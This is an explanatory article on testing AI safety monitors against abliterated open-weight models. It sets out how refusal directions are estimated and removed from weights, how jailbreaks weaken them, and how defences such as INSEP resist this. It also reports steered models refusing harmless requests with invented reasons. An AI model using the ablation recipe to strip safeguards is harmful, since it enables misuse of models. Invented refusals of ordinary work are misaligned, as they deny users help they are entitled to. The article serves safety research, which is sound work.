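# Testing safety monitors on abliterated open-weight models

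## What are open-weight models, refusals and safety monitors?

A company that runs an AI chat system has two main ways to stop its language model from helping with something harmful. It can train the model to refuse, and it can add a safety monitor, which is separate software that blocks harmful requests or replies. Most products use both, so when a harmful request fails, an outsider often cannot tell which one stopped it.

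Researchers can separate a safety monitor's effect from the model's own refusals by testing the monitor on an abliterated model, which is a freely downloadable model that someone has edited so that it rarely refuses requests. In the basic setup, they place the monitor in front of the model, send the pair a mix of harmful and harmless requests, and count what the monitor blocks. Few published tests use exactly this setup, and most figures on monitors come from ordinary models that still refuse.

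### Open weights

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to produce text. The developer of a closed model such as Claude or Gemini keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

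Releasing an open-weight model is hard to undo. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Nobody can reliably recall those copies or centrally track what their owners do with them.

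### One request, from user to reply

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot to write an email that impersonates a bank and collects passwords. In a system that monitors both prompts and replies, a prompt monitor checks the request before it reaches the protected model, which is the model that answers users. If the monitor classifies the request as harmful, the system sends a fixed refusal and the protected model never runs. Otherwise, the protected model receives the request and may refuse it on its own. If it writes the email instead, a reply monitor checks the text, and the system either delivers it or replaces it with a refusal.

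A monitor can therefore block the request or the model's response, or the model itself can refuse. The user may see much the same apology in each case.

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) gives a compact formula for a system whose monitor reads the request and the reply together. Call the request $x$, the model's draft $y$, and the monitor's label $s$, where 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe. The user receives a response $r$. If $s = 1$, then $r$ is the draft. If $s = 0$, then $r$ is a fixed refusal. Summing over every draft the model might write gives the probability of each response:

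$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y)$$

The first factor depends on the protected model, and refusal training affects it by making the draft more likely to be a refusal already. The second factor depends on the monitor. If the monitor reads only text, abliterating the model changes the first factor but not the second.

A harmful reply has to get past both the model's refusals and the monitor. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitors built to resist deliberate attacks, counts an attack as successful only when the monitor allows the exchange and a judge finds that the model's reply meets the attacker's harmful goal.

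### Refusals live in the weights, monitors do not

During pre-training, a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. During post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant, and this is mostly when it learns to refuse requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes pre-training on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), followed by post-training that taught the models, among other things, to refuse a wide range of content such as advice on crime. The refusal behaviour is part of the weights that training produces, not a separate module that someone could remove, but a later edit to the weights can weaken it.

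*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained its ChatGPT models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. For GPT-5, the company moved to an approach it calls safe-completions. One stage of that training scores each reply for safety and for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two scores. A clearly unsafe reply therefore scores zero however helpful it is, while a general answer to a borderline question can still score well if it leaves out operational detail. A model trained this way may answer directly, give only the safe part of an answer, or decline and suggest something else. This makes refusals harder to distinguish from answers than they were a few years ago, which complicates any test that has to sort replies into the two categories.

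An external monitor, or runtime filter, can block or rewrite a model's output without touching its computation, whereas safety fine-tuning changes the distribution of replies that the model itself produces (Isaac and Gervais, 2026, *Ablating Safety*). Anyone who downloads gpt-oss gets its refusals, because refusal training changes the weights, but not the filters that OpenAI runs around its own products. OpenAI therefore warns that some developers will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its products. It called the gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems that use the model.

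Whoever hosts the model installs and adjusts the monitor, and can switch it off. Casper and colleagues call switching it off trivial for anyone who has the model. A monitor therefore protects against users who reach the model through someone else's service, but not against a person who runs a private copy and does not want a monitor.

### Three kinds of monitor

Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Some check the user's prompt before it reaches the protected model. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does this, returning a safe or unsafe verdict and a score for each category of harm. It is meant to handle openly harmful, borderline and disguised requests, as well as prompts in languages other than English. A prompt guard saves the compute needed to generate a reply that shouldn't be sent, but it has to decide without knowing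 what the protected model would have written.

Other guard models check the reply. The one in *SentGuard* (2026) does this while the protected model is writing. Its instructions include the user's question as context but tell it to judge only the reply. It gives its verdict (safe, uncertain or unsafe) first, so the system can act without waiting for the full explanation. The system might then stop the reply, replace the rest with a refusal, or restrict the model to general safety information.

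The same guard model can check both prompts and replies. The Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard families, which *AprielGuard* (2025) uses for comparison, all do both. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two checks in an "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the reply alongside it, because some replies look harmless unless they are read with the request.

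An activation probe does not read text at all. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These are its activations, and they carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. The simplest version is short enough to write out. If $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, and $w$ is a list of weights that the probe has learned, the raw score is

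$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The probe adds a learned constant, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number exceeds a chosen limit.

Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. They reuse numbers that the protected model has to compute anyway, while checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the bill. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) built a more elaborate probe for Llama-3.1-8B with 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as the model itself. It ran in under a millisecond, while a typical reply takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

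Probes have weaknesses too. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until they redesigned the probes, and their most accurate system still passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model. A probe also needs access to the protected model's internals and is trained for that particular model. Khatri and colleagues did not check whether theirs would work on another.

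### Thresholds, recall and false positives

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to set the threshold at which a score is high enough to act on. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones.

Two numbers describe the result. Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, provides figures that make a convenient example. He set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then ran 647 harmful requests past it. Meta's Llama Guard 3, reading only the prompts, flagged 77% of the requests when they stated their aim plainly. Turning those percentages into counts, with rounding, gives this table:

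| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 498 | 149 | 647 |
| Harmless requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 498 out of 647, or 77%. The false positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Some papers report the miss rate instead of recall. Wang and colleagues call it the pass guardrail rate, and here it would be 149 out of 647, or 23%.

Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% recall. Karne set all his monitors to the same 1% false positive rate, so their recall can be compared. Qwen3Guard flagged 89% of the same plainly worded requests, WildGuard 88%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 74%. Kramár and colleagues instead chose thresholds that minimised a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting most, so their recall figures aren't directly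 comparable with Karne's.

Even a 1% false positive rate can make most flags wrong when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful. With the rates in the table, the guard would flag 770 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. This share, called precision, depends on how common harmful requests are. It is 83% in the table, where they are far more common. Companies that run monitors on live traffic therefore aim for a rate much lower than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version.

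Llama Guard 3 read only the prompts, so it would have caught the same 498 requests whichever model it was protecting. The table includes no data on the protected model, so readers can't tell how many of those requests the model would have refused anyway.

### Models that do not refuse

People call almost any model that seldom refuses "uncensored", but these models are made in quite different ways. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on one large sharing site between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers found candidates by keyword and had a language model sort them, so the figure is an estimate. They name three main techniques, all of which target the refusals in the weights rather than any external filter.

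The first technique, abliteration, removes or reduces an open-weight model's refusals by direction ablation. This deletes the part of the model's activations that lies along a "refusal direction", which on average separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) calls abliteration the standard recipe behind popular uncensored models. An uncensored fine-tune instead comes from further training, typically on example conversations in which the assistant always complies. That training can also teach the model new skills or a new style. The last technique, merging, blends the weights of an uncensored model with those of another model.

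The categories overlap in practice. One commercial model in the 10a Labs survey combined fine-tuning with a direction edit. Isaac and Gervais write that practitioners use "abliteration" to mean a temporary change while the model runs, a permanent change to the weights, or any uncensored release that follows. When reading a monitor test, it helps to check which of these the researchers had.

The choice of technique matters because each affects behaviour differently. Isaac and Gervais compared several on small open-weight models, using legitimate security tasks and a few harmful requests outside the permitted scope. Removing a single refusal direction raised the rate of unsafe answers to the harmful requests from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on the legitimate tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Fine-tuning on the security tasks alone raised that score to 0.87, with unsafe answers at 13%. These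 percentages are rough because the test suite had only ten harmful requests. Even with the refusal direction removed, about half of the harmful requests drew no unsafe answer, so we can't assume that every abliterated model answers everything.

A base model is a model that has been pre-trained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. It has no training in refusing requests or following instructions, so it may respond to a question by continuing the text in an unhelpful way. It may also lack some of the harmful knowledge that was on the internet. For example, OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity.

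A helpful-only model is a developer's own version of a model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions such a version, which "does not include any safeguards". When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign on its own, the finished model refused the tasks, so the company tested the helpful-only version, which fell well short of running one. Because a helpful-only model never learned to refuse, it doesn't need abliteration, which might change something else in the model. But Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, and outside researchers who want a capable assistant that does not refuse usually have to modify an open-weight model.

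## How does direction ablation remove refusals?

Direction ablation removes refusals without further training. It works on many models because their refusals depend heavily on one direction in the activations. Researchers still disagree about whether that direction is the whole mechanism.

### Activations and the residual stream

Each token's list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long, starts as a fixed representation of the token. Each layer computes new values from the list and adds them to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

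Each layer makes two additions. An attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's list separately. If $h$ is a token's activation at the start of a layer, then in simplified form

$$\tilde{h} = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \tilde{h} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{h})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

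A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number, so we can talk about directions in that space. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions. On this view, the further an activation lies along the direction for "negative sentiment", the more strongly the model represents the text as negative. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) investigates whether refusal works this way too.

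The team's earlier forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, says they first tried to trace refusals to particular neurons and attention heads, but found only a rough outline that explained little. They then guessed that many different harmful requests all produce the same intermediate signal, and that this signal puts the model into a "should refuse" mode. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals, and adding it to a harmless request should cause one.

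### Estimating the refusal direction

The estimate is a subtraction of two averages. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and average the activations, giving $\mu$. Do the same for harmless requests, giving $\nu$. The difference $d = \mu - \nu$ points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one, and dividing it by its own length gives a vector of length one:

$$r = \frac{\mu - \nu}{\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert}$$

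Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Let the harmful average be $(3, 2)$ and the harmless average $(0, -2)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

Averaging helps because individual requests differ in many ways unrelated to refusal, such as length and topic (fraud or malware, for example). Over a varied set, much of this variation cancels out, leaving what the harmful requests have in common that the harmless ones lack.

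The direction may not represent refusal itself. An ordinary chat model refuses most of the harmful set and answers most of the harmless set, so the difference in activations could reflect the danger in the request, the model's preparation to decline, or a mixture. In the forum post, the team called it the "refusal direction" for convenience, and allowed that it might stand for "harm", "danger" or something with no clear meaning. This matters for monitors that read activations, because a model's activations might still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after it has stopped refusing.

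### Removing the direction

Direction ablation takes an activation $h$, measures how much of it lies along $r$, and subtracts that part:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the component of $h$ along $r$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. Subtracting 2.0 times $r$, which is $(1.2, 1.6)$, leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The new component along $r$ is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, and the part of $h$ at right angles to $r$ is unchanged. This example loses one of its two dimensions, while a real model loses one of thousands.

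The same operation turns both toy averages, $(3, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, into $(0.96, -0.72)$. Typical harmful and harmless requests now look identical at this point in the model, although individual requests still differ in other directions. Direction ablation applies to every request, so it also moves the harmless average and can affect a model's ordinary behaviour.

Researchers can carry out this subtraction while the model runs, leaving the weights alone. They can also build it into the weights. Each component that writes to the residual stream does so by multiplying some internal result $z$ by a matrix $W$. The edit replaces that matrix with

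$$W' = (I - r r^\top)\, W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and $r r^\top$ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector along $r$. In the toy case,

$$I - r r^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

A component that used to write $Wz = (2, 1)$ now writes $(0.64 \times 2 - 0.48 \times 1,\; -0.48 \times 2 + 0.36 \times 1) = (0.8, -0.6)$, the same result as the subtraction above.

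The two versions are equivalent because the residual stream is a sum. If no component writes along $r$, the total has nothing along $r$ either. Arditi and colleagues prove this, so their results for the temporary version also hold for the permanent one. The permanent version is the one that spread. It produces a model of the same size and design as the original, which people can copy and run like any other, and making it requires no examples of harmful answers.

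### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment.

Each reply received two scores. The refusal score recorded whether it contained a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score recorded whether Meta's Llama Guard 2 labelled it safe. The safety score was included because a reply can contain no stock phrases and still be incoherent or harmless.

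The paper's bar chart shows that the models refused nearly all 100 requests before the edit. After it, they refused less often and began giving unsafe replies. The paper concludes that this simple change to the weights can "nearly eliminate refusal behavior". In one example, Llama 3 70B declined to write a defamatory article about a US president before the edit, but afterward wrote one in the style of a tabloid exposé.

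In the reverse test, the team added the difference vector to the activations for 100 harmless instructions. In the toy case, adding $(3, 4)$ to the harmless average $(0, -2)$ gives $(3, 2)$, the harmful average. The models began to refuse ordinary requests and invented reasons for refusing. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. In the forum post, the same model refuses to list five books on machine learning, saying that would be unethical.

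Adding the same direction makes the models fluently refuse harmless requests, which considerably strengthens the case that the direction controls refusal. Deleting the direction might have stopped refusals only by damaging the models in general, but such damage wouldn't explain why adding the direction produces refusals.

A second experiment gives exact figures, which are less uniform. The team ran permanently edited models on 159 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench, and used HarmBench's own classifier to count how often the models carried out the request. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message.

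| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is shorter and has no such guidance. Arditi and colleagues speculate that the edit disables the model's trained tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow instructions, including an instruction to be careful. Their explanation fits the table well. The same abliterated model may therefore comply with most harmful requests under one system prompt and few under another, so a report of a monitor test should state which system prompt the model had.

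The edit became popular quickly. In a later comment under the forum post, a supervisor of the project counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on one large sharing site. Three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. The name covers adaptations of the method as well as the original.

### One direction or several?

Later studies have found that refusal has more structure than the single internal switch the 2024 result seems to suggest.

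Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. They may lack some capability, such as access to live data, or the question may be too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 sets of prompts covering these kinds of refusal, along with harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. They estimated a separate direction from each set in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

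The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If a single direction controlled every refusal, the values should have been close to 1. On Gemma 2 9B they were typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals due to missing information or missing capabilities.

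Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. On a test set split evenly between prompts that called for a refusal and prompts that did not, Gemma refused at least 92% of each half. The wording of the refusals varied more than their number. A direction derived from vague questions produced short expressions of confusion, while one derived from safety prompts produced refusals that mentioned harm and illegality.

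Removing directions showed larger differences. Joad and colleagues counted how many refusals disappeared on prompts that the original models had refused. Removing a direction estimated from one of the 11 sets eliminated 0% to 14% of refusals on Gemma, 14% to 39% on Llama 3 and 1% to 74% on Qwen. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated 81%, about 70% and 87%, respectively. The paper also reports that removing a safety direction sharply reduces safety refusals but leaves many other kinds in place. This is hard to reconcile with its figure for Gemma, where removing the main safety direction eliminated only 1.8% of refusals, so the result for the mixed direction is clearer.

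The mixed direction is still a single direction, so the finding doesn't refute the 2024 claim that removing one direction can eliminate most refusals. But it shows that the choice of examples used to compute the average matters a great deal. It also suggests that monitor tests could miscount safety refusals, because a model abliterated using safety examples might still say that it can't open a file or that a question is unclear, and a careless judge could count those replies.

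To find out why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split an activation into a small number of more interpretable features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style. On this account, each of the 11 directions is a different mix of features that includes the common core.

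*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) takes another route to several dimensions. Instead of averaging, its method searches for directions that control refusal, and it looks for whole families of them at once. Such a family forms a cone, which consists of every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to each other and the $\lambda_i$ are not all zero. In a cone with two dimensions, for instance, $b_1$ strengthens refusal, $b_2$ strengthens refusal, and so does any blend such as $0.6\, b_1 + 0.8\, b_2$. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it covered, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

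In current models, even a refusal mechanism with five dimensions seems to fail when it loses one, because its features do not act as backups for one another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept that refusal involves several features and show that removing the ordinary difference-of-means direction still sharply raises the rate of harmful answers in four models. They call this "fail-open", by analogy with a lock that opens when the power goes out.

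Much of the dispute therefore comes from confusing how many directions refusal involves with how many must be removed to disable it. Refusal appears to involve several directions, but removing one well-chosen direction is often enough to disable most of it, and abliteration depends only on that.

Coalson and Hong also found that six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) all weaken the same direction, by up to 83%. A successful jailbreak thus has a similar effect to abliteration, but it lasts for only one conversation and doesn't require access to the weights.

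The proposed remedy is to train real backups for the refusal direction. Each round of training finds a refusal direction, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and teaches the model to refuse without them. The six jailbreaks succeeded against models trained this way 1.6% of the time on average. Those attacks change the prompt and leave the weights alone, so the figure does not measure resistance to abliteration.

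### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before their final answer. This text can be a second source of refusals, because the model may write that a request is dangerous and then use that statement as input when it generates the answer.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied this in one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The study used the 100 JailbreakBench requests, all of which the model normally refused. It tested steering, a slight variation on ablation that subtracts a fixed amount of the refusal direction instead of however much is present. In the toy case, steering $h = (2, 1)$ by the full difference $(3, 4)$ gives $(-1, -3)$, whose component along $r$ is $-3$ rather than the $0$ that ablation would leave.

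The team varied what happened to the reasoning:

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering reversed only 39% of refusals, or 43% with a direction taken from the end of the reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised the share to 70%, so the reasoning had been keeping the model from answering. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, it answered almost every request. The new reasoning also had an effect of its own, since it led to answers for about half the requests even without steering (last row).

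Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant to changes in activations alone. But the 94% condition is the closest match for abliterated models, because a permanent edit to the weights is active while the model writes its reasoning, leaving no unaffected chain of thought that could lead to a refusal. This is an inference from a steering experiment on one model, and a direct test of ablation could give a different result. The team also did not establish which parts of the reasoning, if any, cause the final decision.

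### A defence that hides the direction

Developers can't stop people from editing open weights, but they can try to make direction ablation less effective. Several earlier defences train a model to keep refusing after someone removes its refusal direction. But harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations in these models, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from other examples and remove that one.

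Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to take away the difference itself. Their defence trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that an attacker would estimate. If $p = r \cdot h$ is the position of a request along that direction, they measure separability as

$$D = \frac{(\text{mean of } p \text{ for harmful} - \text{mean of } p \text{ for harmless})^2}{\text{variance of } p \text{ for harmful} + \text{variance of } p \text{ for harmless}}$$

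The toy averages are 3.4 and $-1.6$ along $r$, a gap of 5. If each group has a variance of 1, then $D = 25/2 = 12.5$, and the two groups hardly overlap. If training narrows the gap to 0.2 and the variances stay the same, $D$ falls to 0.02. The direction between the averages then carries almost no information about which requests are harmful, and deleting it should have little effect on refusals. Because $D$ divides by the variance, shrinking all the activations doesn't lower it. Halving them would halve both the gap and the spread, and $D$ would stay at 12.5.

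A model could also reach a low score by losing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which would ruin its refusals. INSEP's training therefore rewards the model for reproducing its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. Each training step concentrates on the harmful and harmless prompts that are still easiest to separate. To meet these demands, the model has to base its refusals on something that a difference of averages doesn't capture.

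Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, four of which edit the weights. After standard direction ablation, Qwen2.5-7B had a harm score of 0.80 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP, where 1 means full compliance with forbidden requests. The most effective attack against the defended model, an automated search for the best version of the edit, reached 0.17, compared with 0.85 on the undefended model. The defended model kept its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and refused harmless questions only slightly more often.

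The team ranked the defences by a score that multiplies three quantities: safety under attack, the worst of three measures of answer quality, and the share of MMLU performance that the model kept. The score includes more than harm because a broken model also gets a low harm score. One competing defence cut harm to 0.003 on a small Llama model, but that model refused 86% of harmless prompts. Averaged over the eight models, INSEP scored 0.80, the next-best defence 0.56 and the undefended models 0.47. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model.

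These results cover a limited kind of attacker. In most of the tests, the prompts used to estimate the direction overlapped heavily with INSEP's training data, although the team reports that the defence also held when the attacker used entirely separate prompts. The team did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a new direction on the defended model, as the work on cones does, or one who retrains the model on harmful examples. They expect that someone will eventually develop a weight edit that looks for more complicated patterns than a difference of averages. They say INSEP makes abliteration harder, but do not claim that it makes the edit impossible.

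If developers adopt defences like this, a model that researchers abliterate for a monitor test may still refuse many of their requests.

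## What else changes in an abliterated model?

Abliterated models often still refuse some requests, even if they had no special defence against abliteration. The edit can also make a model less able to answer, or make it comply but give answers with no harmful content. These problems all change what reaches the monitor in a test, and they vary a great deal between models and between versions of the edit.

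### Refusals that survive the edit

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) examines whether refusals are harder to remove when safety training starts during pre-training instead of post-training. The study used six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that other researchers had pre-trained on different data. One version learned from an unfiltered mixture, and another only from text that classifiers had rated safe. A third added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text. Two more built on the third, one with tags that mark harmful text and one with example refusals. The last combined all of these safety measures.

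The team added four widely used models and made an abliterated copy of each of the ten, giving 20 systems. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 labelled every reply as a refusal or an answer.

The version with all the ingredients still refused most harmful prompts after abliteration, and it changed the least of the six. Adding either tags or example refusals to the rewritten text also helped preserve refusals. With the rewritten text alone, the model refused the most harmful prompts before abliteration but answered many of them afterward. The unfiltered and safe-only versions also lost refusals. Among the standard models, SmolLM2, GLM-4 and especially Llama 3.3 lost refusals, while Qwen3 lost none.

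Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the combined recipe spreads safety signals across many features, so that removing one direction leaves others intact. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six versions used refusals as its only safety ingredient. Each system was tested on 50 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

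The edit may also have been weak. As the team describes it, their method subtracts each group's average from its activations, then finds the direction in which the activations vary most. In the toy example, this moves the harmful average $(3, 2)$ and the harmless average $(0, -2)$ to the same point, $(0, 0)$. This removes the difference between the averages, which standard direction ablation uses. The method instead finds the direction of greatest variation within the groups, which may have little to do with refusal. If a model kept refusing, the edit may therefore have removed the wrong direction.

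The study suggests that models are bad at reporting which requests they have refused. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all their own families' replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that GPT-5 counted as answers. Several models also missed refusals in replies from abliterated models. The published comparison uses only unedited models as judges, so it doesn't show how well an abliterated model recognises its own refusals.

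GPT-5 was a better judge of refusals than OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b. Two people labelled the same 200 replies and agreed on 195. GPT-5's refusal counts had a correlation of 0.98 with the human counts, while the correlation for gpt-oss-20b was negative.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) is a later comparison that covers larger models and more kinds of edit. Young took five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer, and applied three direction-based edits to all ten. He also applied a fourth edit, which adjusts parts of the model, without estimating a direction, until their outputs on harmful prompts resemble their outputs on harmless ones. The smallest pair received one further edit, for a total of 42 edited models. Each received 972 harmful prompts, and the guard model WildGuard labelled the refusals.

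The table shows the share of prompts that the eight larger models refused. The last two columns give the lowest and highest rates among the four edits.

| Model | Unedited | Lowest after an edit | Highest after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 33.5% |
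| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 32.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |

One edit left Gemma 4 refusing as often as before, while another removed almost all its refusals. Knowing that a model has been abliterated is therefore not enough to predict how often it still refuses.

Young tested whether newer models resist these edits better and found no consistent pattern. After direction-based edits, the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher on Olmo 3.1 than on OLMo 2, but about the same on the two Mistral models. Chance also affects the results, because the software that searches for the best version of each edit uses a random seed. When Young repeated the search with a different seed on the smallest pair of models, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2.

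The remaining refusals can also cluster by topic. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's on prompts about malicious code, but 7 points lower on the other prompts. A tester who used such a model could get many answers to requests about fraud and very few to requests about malware.

Model design explains some of the variation. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each number in a component's output separately before adding the output to the residual stream. The permanent edit removes the refusal direction before this step, and the rescaling can bring part of it back. In the toy case, an edited component writes $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Doubling the second number gives $(0.8, -1.2)$, whose projection onto $r$ is $0.48 - 0.96 = -0.48$.

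Young tried a version of one edit that corrects for the rescaling. It lowered refusals on all four Gemma and OLMo models, by 3 to 20 points. But Gemma 4 lost an average of 21 points across five ability tests, with a 53-point drop on one coding test.

### Answers that are not harmful

A model can comply with a harmful request and still produce nothing harmful. Its reply may be too vague to use, factually wrong or off topic.

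Across the edited versions of Young's eight larger models, WildGuard labelled 32% of replies as refusals, and the HarmBench classifier labelled 75% of the rest as harmful. Only about half of the harmful prompts therefore produced a harmful reply ($0.68 \times 0.75 \approx 0.51$). Some of the other replies might have become harmful had they continued, since about two-thirds of all non-refused replies reached the study's length limit.

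These figures depend heavily on the judge, the person or model that labels the replies. Young compared WildGuard with a simple search for stock refusal phrases. The two methods gave different labels to 8% of replies from the unedited models and 28% of replies from the 42 edited models. The overall refusal rates, 40% by keyword and 32% by WildGuard, are closer than this disagreement suggests because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Keyword matching counted more refusals partly because edited models often answer a request and then add a warning that contains a stock phrase.

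A second guard model, Qwen3Guard, agreed with WildGuard much more closely than keywords did. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 for the two guard models and 0.39 for WildGuard and keywords. But nobody checked these labels by hand, and two guard models can make the same mistakes.

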